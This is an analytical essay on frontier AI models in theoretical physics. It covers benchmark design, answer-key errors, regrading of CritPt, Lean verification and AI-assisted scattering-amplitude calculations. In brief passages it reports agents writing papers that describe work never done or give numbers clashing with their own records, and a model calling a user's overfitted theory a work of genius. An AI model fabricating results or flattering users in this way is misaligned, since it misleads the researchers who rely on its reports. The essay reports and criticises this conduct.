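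Their best example is the problem about oscillation frequencies, whose prompt names a 2016 paper and specifies the geometry in that paper's notation. A human couldn't begin without reading the paper, yet Astra and Opus solved the problem on the isolated track. They very likely learned the notation in training, from the paper itself or from later work that repeats it. But the example covers only two of the five agents. DeepSeek solved the problem with web access and failed without it, as one would expect of a model that had to look the paper up.

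The evidence is weaker for the test as a whole. The two tracks have nearly equal totals, but 41 of the 250 grades differ between them. An agent succeeded only with the web in 22 cases and only without it in 19.

| Agent | Solved only with web search | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 3 | 0 |
| Opus | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 |
| GLM | 6 | 11 |

With only one run per track, nobody can tell how many of these changes are due to web access rather than chance. A paired calculation puts the average benefit of web access at about 1 percentage point, plus or minus 5. The true margin is wider because the problems are linked, so a real benefit of five or six points would fit the data.

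Even if the average benefit of web access really is close to zero, memorisation is only one possible reason. Some problems need no literature, such as the game with three holes and the radiating electron, whose prompt supplies all the equations, constants and starting conditions. For the electronic-structure project, the agents received key references on both tracks. Web access could hardly make a difference to these problems, or to the ten that every agent always solved.

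Web access can also cause errors. Opus copied the wrong initial conditions from a paper, and Gemini and GLM copied formulas for the wrong number of dimensions. If searching helps on some problems and misleads on others, the average score can stay about the same even when the agents badly need the literature. Leaked solutions would also keep the averages close, because a model that had seen an answer in training would do equally well on both tracks.

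The agents may instead work the formulas out. The area formula for the black string, for instance, follows in a few lines from the geometry of the spacetime, so an agent that knows the geometry doesn't need to remember the formula. A problem on a "fermion-parity pump" separates recall from derivation a little better, because the expected solution uses a construction from a paper that appeared in May 2026, about four months before Astra's release. Astra, Opus and Gemini all solved it without the web. Either their training data included very recent papers, or they rebuilt the construction from older work. Rebuilding it would be a more valuable skill for research, since a new problem often needs a formula that nobody has written down.

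*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, tested five models on 63 problems that required deriving a published result and 43 that required working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models scored between 49% and 68% on the published results and, without access to outside material, between 19% and 74% on the modified problems. The top score on the modified problems was therefore higher than any score on the published results, while the model that scored 19% did at least 30 points worse than it had on the published results. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best models don't depend on having seen the result and that some weaker ones might.

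TheoPhysEval gives good evidence that Astra and Opus memorised a lot of specialised notation and method in training, much as an expert does, but little evidence that they memorised finished answers, which were unpublished. To find out how much the models recall and how much they derive, the organisers could test them on problems that depend on papers published after their training ended, running each problem several times with and without the paper.

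## Errors in the answer keys of physics tests

When the organisers of TheoPhysEval first graded Astra, it appeared to have failed six or seven problems. The score of nearly 90% was a surprise because, according to Kagan-Kans, Raju had reported at a colloquium in September that leading models could solve about 60% of the set. The organisers gave Astra the experts' solutions and prompted it to find its mistakes, but its output attributed the mistakes to the experts' solutions.

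Raju described what followed in a post on X, which the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. Astra first scored in the "late eighties", with Opus close behind. The organisers went back to the experts, who "in multiple instances" found subtle errors deep in their calculations. Chandra and colleagues add that the corrected solution agreed with Astra's in every one of these cases.

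Neither the paper nor Raju's post on X gives the number of changed answers. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so an initial score in the high eighties means 43 or 44 correct answers, and a final count of 49 implies that five or six grades changed. The number of faulty expert solutions may be slightly lower, because the organisers also accepted more answers to two ambiguous prompts, which could have changed a grade.

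So roughly a tenth of the original key was wrong, even though the expert contributors had chosen the problems themselves and often only had to adapt their own published calculations. If their first solutions count as an attempt at the test, the contributors got 44 or 45 of the 50 problems right, slightly fewer than Opus. People probably check a paper more carefully than an answer to a test question, so the error rate in published physics may be lower.

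The experts settled each case by finding a specific mistake in their own work, and they used Astra's answer to locate it. Tabarrok therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. Still, the wording of the organisers' question counts in Astra's favour, because it assumed that Astra was wrong, and language models often go along with what a user assumes.

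### Checking old papers

Andreas Karch wrote one of the wrong answers. He now runs his old papers through Astra, one a day, to look for errors he missed, and told Kagan-Kans that it "has something to say" about nearly every one. A comment can be mistaken or concern a misprint that changes no conclusion, so this doesn't establish how many of the papers contain serious errors.

A much larger project shows how often that second possibility may arise. In November, Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of these are the model's own errors. Handmer's announcement describes an audit of 50,000 papers, but most were only screened for problems like plagiarism and retractions, and the screening found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer reading of 659 papers, or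 about 1.3 per paper.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the claims. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper about the relation between a galaxy's mass and its heavy-element content. Torrey thought the paper's statement that its simulations matched observations was perhaps generous, but the evidence supported it. The model's proposed correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. This sample is too small to show how many of the 872 claims are false, but it does show that someone has to check them.

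Karch is in a better position than most people to do so, since he wrote the papers and can quickly dismiss a false alarm. The disputes in TheoPhysEval were also easier to settle because they concerned numbers that both sides could recompute, whereas deciding whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement.

### Errors that the recheck could miss

The organisers began their recheck with problems where the agents' answers differed from the key. The paper doesn't describe anyone reopening a problem on which Astra and the expert agreed, which leaves five possible cases.

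| Expert's first answer | Astra's answer | What the recheck does | Astra's final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Nothing | Pass, deserved |
| Right | Wrong | Confirms the key | Fail, deserved |
| Wrong | Right | Corrects the key | Pass, deserved |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Corrects the key | Fail, deserved |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Nothing | Pass, undeserved |

A recheck of this kind can only raise Astra's score or leave it unchanged. The corrections may all be right, and grading an agent against answers that their authors have withdrawn would make no sense. But the recheck misses any error that the expert and the model both made.

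Independent mistakes will rarely produce the same long number. A shared error is more likely when the expert and the agent use the same source, such as a paper with a misprinted formula. For the black string, both would start from the equations of the same 2020 paper. A model might also repeat the mistake of an AI tool that had helped a contributor write the key. If Astra repeats one in five of the experts' mistakes, we would expect one or two undetected errors in addition to the five or six that were found. One in five is a guess, but even three shared errors would only lower Astra's score to 46 out of 50.

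Opus's answers are a partial check on the corrected key. They match it on 46 problems, and for each of the three problems that Opus failed and Astra solved, the organisers found a specific reason for the failure. But Opus learned from much the same literature as Astra and may have picked up the same mistakes.

A blind recheck would be more convincing, with a second physicist solving each of the 50 problems without seeing the key or any agent's output. This could expose shared errors. It would also guard against the influence of Astra's objections, since an expert who rereads a solution after seeing one may look for a way to reach Astra's number. Finally, it would measure how often specialists get such calculations wrong, which is needed to judge whether models have overtaken them.

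Rechecking all 50 answers would take up to 50 working days, spread over many fields, if the right specialist needed a day or less for each problem. Checking only a sample would save time but leave considerable uncertainty. If physicists rechecked a random 15 of the roughly 44 undisputed answers and found no errors, as many as six of the others could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

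### Six tests and 250 rejected answers

A month before TheoPhysEval appeared, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported similar faults in older tests. The group, based mainly at Yale, examined six widely used sets of physics questions. On four of them, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, on 502 questions, and automatic graders rejected 250 of the answers. Doctoral students in physics then looked for the cause of each rejection. The question or the reference answer was faulty in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had got the physics wrong in only 12.

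Some of the faults are elementary. In a PHYBench question about a rope around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key as √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. A PRISM-Physics question on an electron's time of flight gives neither a distance nor a speed, but the key lists 33 nanoseconds. In a question about the apparent angles between stars, the key gives −√2 for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such quantities are never negative, so their ratio can't be either. The correct value is 2 − √2.

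The group then dropped or repaired the faulty questions, changed the grading and reran the models. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over repeated attempts and the causes the reviewers assigned.

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
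| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced exercises) | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics (graduate level) | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt (research exercises) | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reported that scores had been as low as 30% and rose as high as 94%, but those figures don't describe a single improvement. On CritPt, the average rose from about 30% to 87.5%, and the model solved 94.4% of the challenges at least once in four attempts. On PRISM-Physics, the average rose from 13% to 94.6%.

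The first four rows have the same weakness as the recheck of TheoPhysEval, because the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed. In HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they discarded 86 of the 98 failures. Of the 116 remaining questions, the model had passed 104, had answered four correctly but been misgraded, and had answered eight incorrectly. Discarding so many failures made a high score almost certain. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved a discarded question correctly and only the key was wrong. That is fair, but nobody reviewed the 104 passes, and in some of them the model may have matched a faulty key.

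The reviewers weren't blinded, since they saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI. Two of them looked at 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third settled. In 34 of these disputes, the question was whether the test question or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect the model's error count. The other 22 were about whether the model was at fault. Adding all 22 to the 12 errors already attributed to the model would give at most 34 errors in 250 rejected answers. The main finding still holds, but the method doesn't justify a figure as precise as "only 12".

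CMT-Benchmark and CritPt give better evidence because their reviewers examined questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired most of the faulty ones instead of dropping them. One CritPt challenge asked for the energy of a set of interacting spins but didn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Specialists wrote the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, and 30 of them needed attention.

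GPT-5.6 Sol's own errors resemble those of Opus and the weaker agents in TheoPhysEval. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that the model still failed at least three times out of four. In one, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, it took a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity, but the sign was correct only for that quantity.

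### Why Astra scored a third on CritPt

The CritPt test seems to contradict Astra's 49 out of 50. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares the test's challenges to the warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 71 challenges, made up of about 190 smaller tasks. The answers are lists of numbers, formulas or short Python functions, and a program grades them. Experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge, yet the Yale reviewers found faults in 21 of the 56 they examined.

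Sous pointed out that Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ranking run by the company Artificial Analysis. Ansari and colleagues didn't regrade Astra, so the best evidence about its score is the result of regrading GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because the official solutions are secret, the reviewers solved 56 of the challenges themselves and graded new answers from GPT-5.6 Sol against their own. The model scored 82.6% with the original wording and 87.5% after the reviewers repaired 19 challenges and dropped two. Faulty wording therefore explains only about five of the roughly 55 points by which the model's score rose from the earlier result.

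The choice of challenges explains little of the difference between the two scores. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is equivalent to 22.6 successes. Even if all of these were among the 56 challenges that the reviewers examined, the original score on those 56 would have been only 40%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 14 of the others, its new score on the full 70 would still be about 66%, twice the published score.

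Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. This is plausible, because the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics together rejected 88 correct answers. But the public ranking gives only a total, so the group couldn't show which CritPt answers the official grader had misjudged. The model may also have had different tools in the two sets of runs. A single reviewer wrote each new solution and was allowed to use AI tools, so the reviewer and the model could have made the same error here too.

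The results for other models support the group's explanation. The table adds Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models.

| Model | Published CritPt score | Corrected score | Published as a share of corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% | 37% |
| Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 66.7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% | 32% |
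| GLM-5.3-Flash | 15.4% | 40.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4% | 28.2% | 19% |

The models rank in the same order by published and corrected scores, and for all but the weakest, the published score is about a third of the corrected one. This pattern would be expected if the official evaluation marked only about a third of correct answers as correct, regardless of the model. A model that solved every challenge would then score not much more than a third, and Astra could be far better than GPT-5.6 Sol without its score showing it. This inference is based on six models and two different sets of questions. Regrading Astra's answers would test it directly.

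Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt. According to Ansari and colleagues, the company changed 31 problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own models and used a different procedure, but its result is consistent with that of the other correction.

Models' trouble with theoretical physics has also been attributed to long chains of reasoning, in which a single wrong sign spoils the result. This is the explanation given by Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a project to build an agent for such problems. It is plausible because a model that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time will finish only 36% of such calculations correctly. GLM did make a sign error in the electronic-structure project. But long chains can account for only a small part of the two thirds of the CritPt score that the strongest models lose, since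 the same kind of model gets most of the challenges right under the Yale grading.

### Tests without an answer key

A test can avoid errors in an answer key by judging work against a set of conditions instead. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) collected unpublished ideas for follow-up research from scientists at US national laboratories, along with the conditions a good paper on each idea would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers, in plasma physics, quantum computing, materials science and other fields. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions for its idea.

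Conditions can also be faulty, and when a paper must meet all of them, a single bad one can fail good work. But faulty conditions can't explain why 114 of the papers also failed a separate integrity check, most often for describing work the agent had never done or giving numbers that conflicted with its own records.

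## Why mathematics moved first, and which parts of physics resemble it

AI's most famous results of autumn 2026 were in mathematics, largely because a computer can check a formal proof and will reject one with a missing step, however well the rest reads. A busy reader, by contrast, may not notice that a research paper describes work nobody did. This difference also gives a way to approach the question The New York Times asked in November, whether physics is next.

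### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had constructed a vortex, driven by a smooth outside force, that shrinks as it speeds up, so that its energy stays finite. Some groups of agents had tried to prove that every flow stays smooth, while others had tried to prove the opposite. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

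On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much broader set of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes 722 papers in 372 groups. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI said each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and it supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs.

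The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a particular function, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. In August, according to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, AI proved a weaker form, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

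Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. There is no version of the proof that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

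### Many attempts and a strict check

These problems have exact statements, so a computer can check whether a proposed solution proves them. An AI company can therefore make a very large number of attempts and have the computer discard the failures.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot, so roughly one problem in eleven led to a published group of results. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. That is still very little time compared with the decade a mathematician could lose by failing at ten problems out of eleven.

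Ten results that OpenAI released in August were even cheaper. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens. Navier–Stokes is the expensive exception, at about 130 billion output tokens. The model that produced those tokens has no public price, but they would cost $6.5 million at Astra's rate of $50 per million.

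Making many attempts is much less useful without a strict check. Suppose one attempt in a hundred at some problem is correct. Then 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and produce three on average. The table shows what happens if the check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers that pass the check | Answers accepted out of 300 | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
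|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 18 | 17% |
| 1 in 5 | 62 | 5% |

Even with a careful referee who catches 19 out of 20 wrong answers, five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. Lean comes close to the first row of the table, but most checks in physics belong in the lower rows.

Strict checks also help in training. A model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely in future. According to 果壳, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says AI succeeded first in mathematics and programming because both have a self-contained way to check answers, which the training depends on.

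But the Navier–Stokes agents had found their proof before Astra wrote it in Lean, so the formal check confirmed the result but apparently did little to guide the search. The agents must have been able to tell promising arguments from bad ones fairly well without it. If models keep that skill in physics, they could be useful even where no program can check their answers. Astra's score on TheoPhysEval supports this, since the agents solved those problems without seeing the answer key.

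Writing proofs in Lean used to be the slow part. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) still described research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. Anthropic, which has used Claude to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, notes that evaluating a new result can take years. Astra's 17 hours are far shorter than that.

### What Lean checks and what it can't

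A spaceship moves at speed u and launches a probe forwards at speed v, as measured on board. How fast does the probe move for someone watching from outside? In Newton's physics the answer is u + v. In Einstein's it is (u + v)/(1 + uv), with all speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. Both rules fit into a few lines of Lean:

```
def newton (u v : ℚ) : ℚ := u + v
def einstein (u v : ℚ) : ℚ := (u + v) / (1 + u * v)

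theorem newton_sum : newton (3/4) (3/4) = 3/2 := by norm_num [newton]
theorem einstein_sum : einstein (3/4) (3/4) = 24/25 := by norm_num [einstein]
```

The first two lines are definitions, and ℚ means the speeds are fractions. Each theorem has a statement and then, after "by", a proof. Here the proof calls an arithmetic routine that builds the detailed steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. If someone changes 24/25 to 23/25, Lean rejects the file.

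As with the two formulas for starlight, Lean accepts both theorems, and only a measurement can show which one describes nature. In 1886, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found that light travelling through flowing water gains only about 43% of the water's speed. Einstein's rule predicts close to that figure, while simple addition predicts 100%.

Definitions can also mislead in less obvious ways. For convenience, Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib, defines any number divided by zero as zero. `einstein 1 (-1) = 0` is therefore a theorem in Lean, even though the physical formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A reader who saw only the theorem might mistake it for a result about light.

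This does little to undermine a proof with 17 million lines, because people only need to examine the definitions that the final statement uses. A bad definition elsewhere can make the proof harder to find but can't make the conclusion false. As Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains, the final theorem of Alpöge's proof uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. The proof relies on only three axioms, all standard in Lean, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rechecked the whole proof with two independent programs, in case Lean had a bug. He also combined it with separately written versions of two statements equivalent to the hypothesis, and the resulting proofs passed too. Physicists have no comparable library of agreed definitions for checking whether an equation describes a real fluid or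 a real star.

### How much of physics has a strict check

In *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, an essay for the Chinese science outlet 返朴, Ren Pingsheng (2026) reframes the Times's question as how much of physics is a game with a referee. Ren argues that more of it is than physicists would like to admit. But the referees differ greatly in strictness.

**Theorems in mathematical physics** can be checked in the same way as the rest of mathematics. Examples include the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, the basis of the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Anthropic announced another on 17 November, a limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with only two dimensions of space. Claude proved that the limit can't be improved, and the proof was verified in Lean.

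The precedent from mathematics applies almost unchanged in this part of physics, but physicists often learn less about nature from the theorems than the headlines suggest. OpenAI notes that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can stop describing a fluid. Finding out what happens next would require following the individual particles. Anthropic acknowledges that its black-hole result doesn't directly describe our universe either.

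**Calculations that others can repeat** make up most of TheoPhysEval and much of a theorist's working week. Another of Anthropic's November results is an example. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that a model universe full of hot gas changes suddenly, at a critical temperature, into one that contains a black hole. Theorists can study the same change in a quantum theory without gravity, but there they didn't know whether it was sudden or gradual. By 2003 they knew which calculations would settle this, but they were so laborious that nobody finished them for more than 20 years. Several copies of Claude worked through every step separately, compared their answers, and found that the change is sudden.

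Agreement between copies of one model is good evidence against slips, such as a lost minus sign. As with TheoPhysEval's answer key, agreement can't rule out an error that all the copies share.

Physicists also test a formula in special cases where they know the answer. For example, someone who has forgotten Einstein's rule for combining speeds could test a guess in two such cases. At everyday speeds it should reduce to u + v, and combining any speed with that of light should give the speed of light. With speeds written as fractions of the speed of light, the formula u + v − uv passes both tests, but it's wrong, because two speeds of 3/4 give 0.9375 instead of 0.96. A third test exposes the mistake. Equal and opposite speeds should cancel, but here they leave u². A program could run tests like these on thousands of candidate formulas with very little computation. The tests would eliminate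 most of the wrong formulas, but passing them doesn't prove a formula correct.

**Approximations** are harder to check, because the physicist may have left out something that matters. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), assumes small swings. If the pendulum swings out to 90 degrees on each side, the period is 18% longer than the formula gives. Physicists know this because they can also solve the pendulum exactly. They can't do that for the electrons in most solids, so they judge an approximation largely by where it has worked before.

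This kind of judgement is difficult to put into a program that grades attempts. It also varies within physics. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) points out that the branches have different standards of evidence. Early in 2026, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle theory, and he wrote for Anthropic that he needed expertise in the field to judge whether its work was accurate. Models have improved since then, but an amateur may still have trouble noticing when one goes wrong. Ren describes a Reddit user whose model kept adding an adjustable parameter to his theory. The theory then fitted the data suspiciously well, and the model's output described it as a work of genius. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a check that is too lenient can reward the wrong thing.

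**Claims that only an experiment can settle** can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can. Daniel Harlow, who works on black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, says in 果壳's account that nobody can give you a machine-checked certificate for the right theory of quantum gravity. Existing measurements rule out most bad theories, and a program could apply many of those measurements automatically, but several consistent theories may survive. A thousand more attempts at a mathematical problem bring a thousand more chances of a proof, whereas here they may only add candidate theories without adding measurements that could rule any out.

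Even mathematics involves more than solving problems whose answers can be strictly checked. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist model", in which progress means proving the major problems that people have listed, with an open-ended one in which people's purposes and experience help determine what the subject becomes. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and also works at the DeepMind Institute. AI's successes of the autumn fit the checklist model very well. Physics has fewer such lists. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list from 2000 included Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, but only because mathematicians had turned questions about fluids and particles into exact statements.

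### What physicists expect

The physicists Chang interviewed for the Times mostly described how they feel about AI, and their remarks are hard to turn into forecasts. Janna Levin, who is hurrying to finish her work before AI does, says little about its content because someone might type it into a model and publish first. Her worry makes sense if AI can quickly complete a theorist's idea, even if AI can't come up with such ideas or show that they describe nature correctly.

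Jim Halverson of Northeastern University hopes that physicists will use AI to build "intellectual skyscrapers", much as the industrial age produced real ones. Michael Brenner of Harvard thinks there has never been a better time to be a physicist and wishes he were a graduate student now. Both have a professional stake in AI's success, because Halverson advises the start-up Physical Superintelligence and Brenner also leads scientific research on AI at Google. Igor Klebanov of Princeton has less experience with the models, but he says his students talk to them around the clock, have trouble sleeping from excitement, and tell him that AI is rapidly getting smarter.

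People at AI companies are more willing to name a date. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in early September that much of science is "a combination of engineering plus mathematics", and that models could be once-in-a-generation scientists in key fields within 12 months. For physics, the argument depends on what "engineering" includes. If it includes building detectors and waiting for data, faster mathematics speeds up only one part of the work.

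A more widely repeated estimate puts physics six to 12 months behind mathematics. 果壳 attributes it to some physicists whom Aaronson knows, and lists Kagan-Kans's article as its only reference. Ren repeats the figure, citing only "some physicists". The estimate therefore seems to come from a few unnamed physicists, through Aaronson and then a journalist. It does not appear to rest on a survey or on an agreed definition of catching up.

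The estimate's meaning depends on the kind of result. Ren suspects it is too cautious for calculations with a definite answer. The dates support this, since TheoPhysEval appeared only about five weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. If the estimate refers to a theoretical proposal as striking as that proof, one should appear between March and September 2027. The estimate can hardly apply to confirmed discoveries, because their timing also depends on experiments.

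Suvrat Raju, who began work on TheoPhysEval while on sabbatical at Google DeepMind, makes a more cautious prediction. According to 果壳, he expects AI to keep doing the calculating and people the thinking for at least a few months, and doesn't know what will happen after that.

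## Research calculations done with AI

Raju's forecast that AI would do the calculating and people the thinking also fits most of the physics research that AI contributed to in 2026. The projects differ mainly in how much the people had to do. A Harvard professor spent two weeks correcting one model's drafts. A team at Anthropic, by contrast, typed one prompt and a few days later had the next step in a calculation that specialists had been extending since 2011. That calculation, like several of the others, concerns scattering amplitudes.

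### Scattering amplitudes and loops

When particles collide, quantum theory gives only the probability of each possible outcome. A scattering amplitude is a formula that turns the energies and directions of all the particles into a complex number, and the squared size of that number gives the probability. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva compare their measurements with predictions made this way.

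Physicists can rarely write down an amplitude exactly, so they approximate it term by term:

amplitude = A₀ + g²A₁ + g⁴A₂ + g⁶A₃ + …

Here g is the strength of the force. Each term stands for a set of diagrams of how the particles might split and merge. The diagrams in A₀ are "trees", which branch but have no closed loops. Those in A₁ have one loop, those in A₂ have two, and so on. If g is small, each further loop is a smaller correction. The strength of the electron's magnetism is a simple example. Tree diagrams give exactly 2, and one loop raises this to 2.00232, within 0.000004 of the measured value.

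Loops are hard because the incoming and outgoing particles don't determine the momentum that flows around them. A physicist has to integrate over all four components of that momentum for each loop, and the number of diagrams also grows quickly. Matt von Hippel (2026), a science writer who used to research amplitudes, writes in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* that the work typically grows exponentially or even factorially with the number of loops. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to 张 (2026) in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*. Von Hippel reports that a speaker at the field's annual conference in 2026 said three loops would probably be enough to predict LHC collisions to within 1%.

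Theorists have gone much further in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a far more symmetric relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. It doesn't describe real particles, but it is useful for testing methods. The formulas can also be interesting in themselves. Krys notes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that similar amplitudes in two theories can reveal a hidden connection between them.

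### Finding an amplitude without the integrals

In this theory, physicists can often avoid the integrals with a method called the bootstrap. They write the answer as a sum of all the functions it could contain, each with an unknown coefficient, then use physical principles to find the coefficients. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) lists the inputs to such a calculation, some of which are known and some of which are educated guesses. They include the types of functions, the symmetries, and the amplitude's behaviour in special cases that someone has already calculated.

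A small example comes from Wilhelm (2024), in *Using Transformers to Compute Scattering Amplitudes*. Two gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, collide and produce a gluon and a Higgs boson. In the simplified theory, each function in the answer corresponds to a "word" made from six letters, a to f, and each letter stands for a combination of the particles' energies and angles. With L loops the words have 2L letters, so at one loop there are 36 possible words. A few rules eliminate most of them:

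| Rule | Words left |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| The first letter is a, b or c | 18 |
| The last letter is d, e or f | 9 |
| a can't stand next to d, b next to e, or c next to f | 6 |
| Exchanging gluons doesn't change the answer | 6, all with the same coefficient |

The remaining words are ae, af, bd, bf, cd and ce, which all have the same coefficient. Comparing with a known case shows that this coefficient is −2, which completes the calculation.

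At eight loops the words have 16 letters. Of the 2.8 trillion possible words, 1.7 billion appear in the answer. The amplitude for six particles needs nine letters, so each loop multiplies the number of possible words by 81, and at nine loops there are about 150 quadrillion. That is too many to list, so researchers build the allowed combinations letter by letter, discard forbidden ones early, and solve a large set of linear equations for the rest.

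### Nine loops from one prompt

In August 2026, von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of his old field's big unsolved problems with the computing power an academic can afford. The six-particle amplitude at nine loops was on his list. Lance Dixon, of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, had led the work that extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel had worked on five, six and seven loops, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). The idea of using nine loops as a test for AI came mainly from Anastasia Volovich, who had proposed it in June at a conference in Dixon's honour.

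In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard for computers. Nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it, but the amount of computation required seemed a more reliable measure of difficulty. Researchers knew in principle how to do a nine-loop calculation. He expected the known method to need far more computing power than academics have, so an AI system would have to invent a better one.

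Anthropic took up the challenge without first contacting Dixon. Its team used Claude Science, the company's system for researchers, to give the model Fable 5.1 one prompt describing the problem, and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours. The model worked for several days, using the bootstrap as Dixon and others had developed it. It did the whole calculation twice, by independent routes, and the results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. These coefficients must belong to a compressed form of the answer, because 新智元 reports that one part alone has 30 billion terms when written out.

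Both routes could still have started from the same wrong assumption about which functions to allow, so Dixon's independent verification matters. The files are also public. The evidence that Claude worked almost unaided is weaker, because it comes from Anthropic. Von Hippel hasn't seen the model's logs, and the company paid him to write about the result, at roughly his rate as a journalist. He signed no nondisclosure agreement and writes that Anthropic didn't change his message. His best argument is that Anthropic used a model it sells to the public, so other scientists will soon notice if the company exaggerated.

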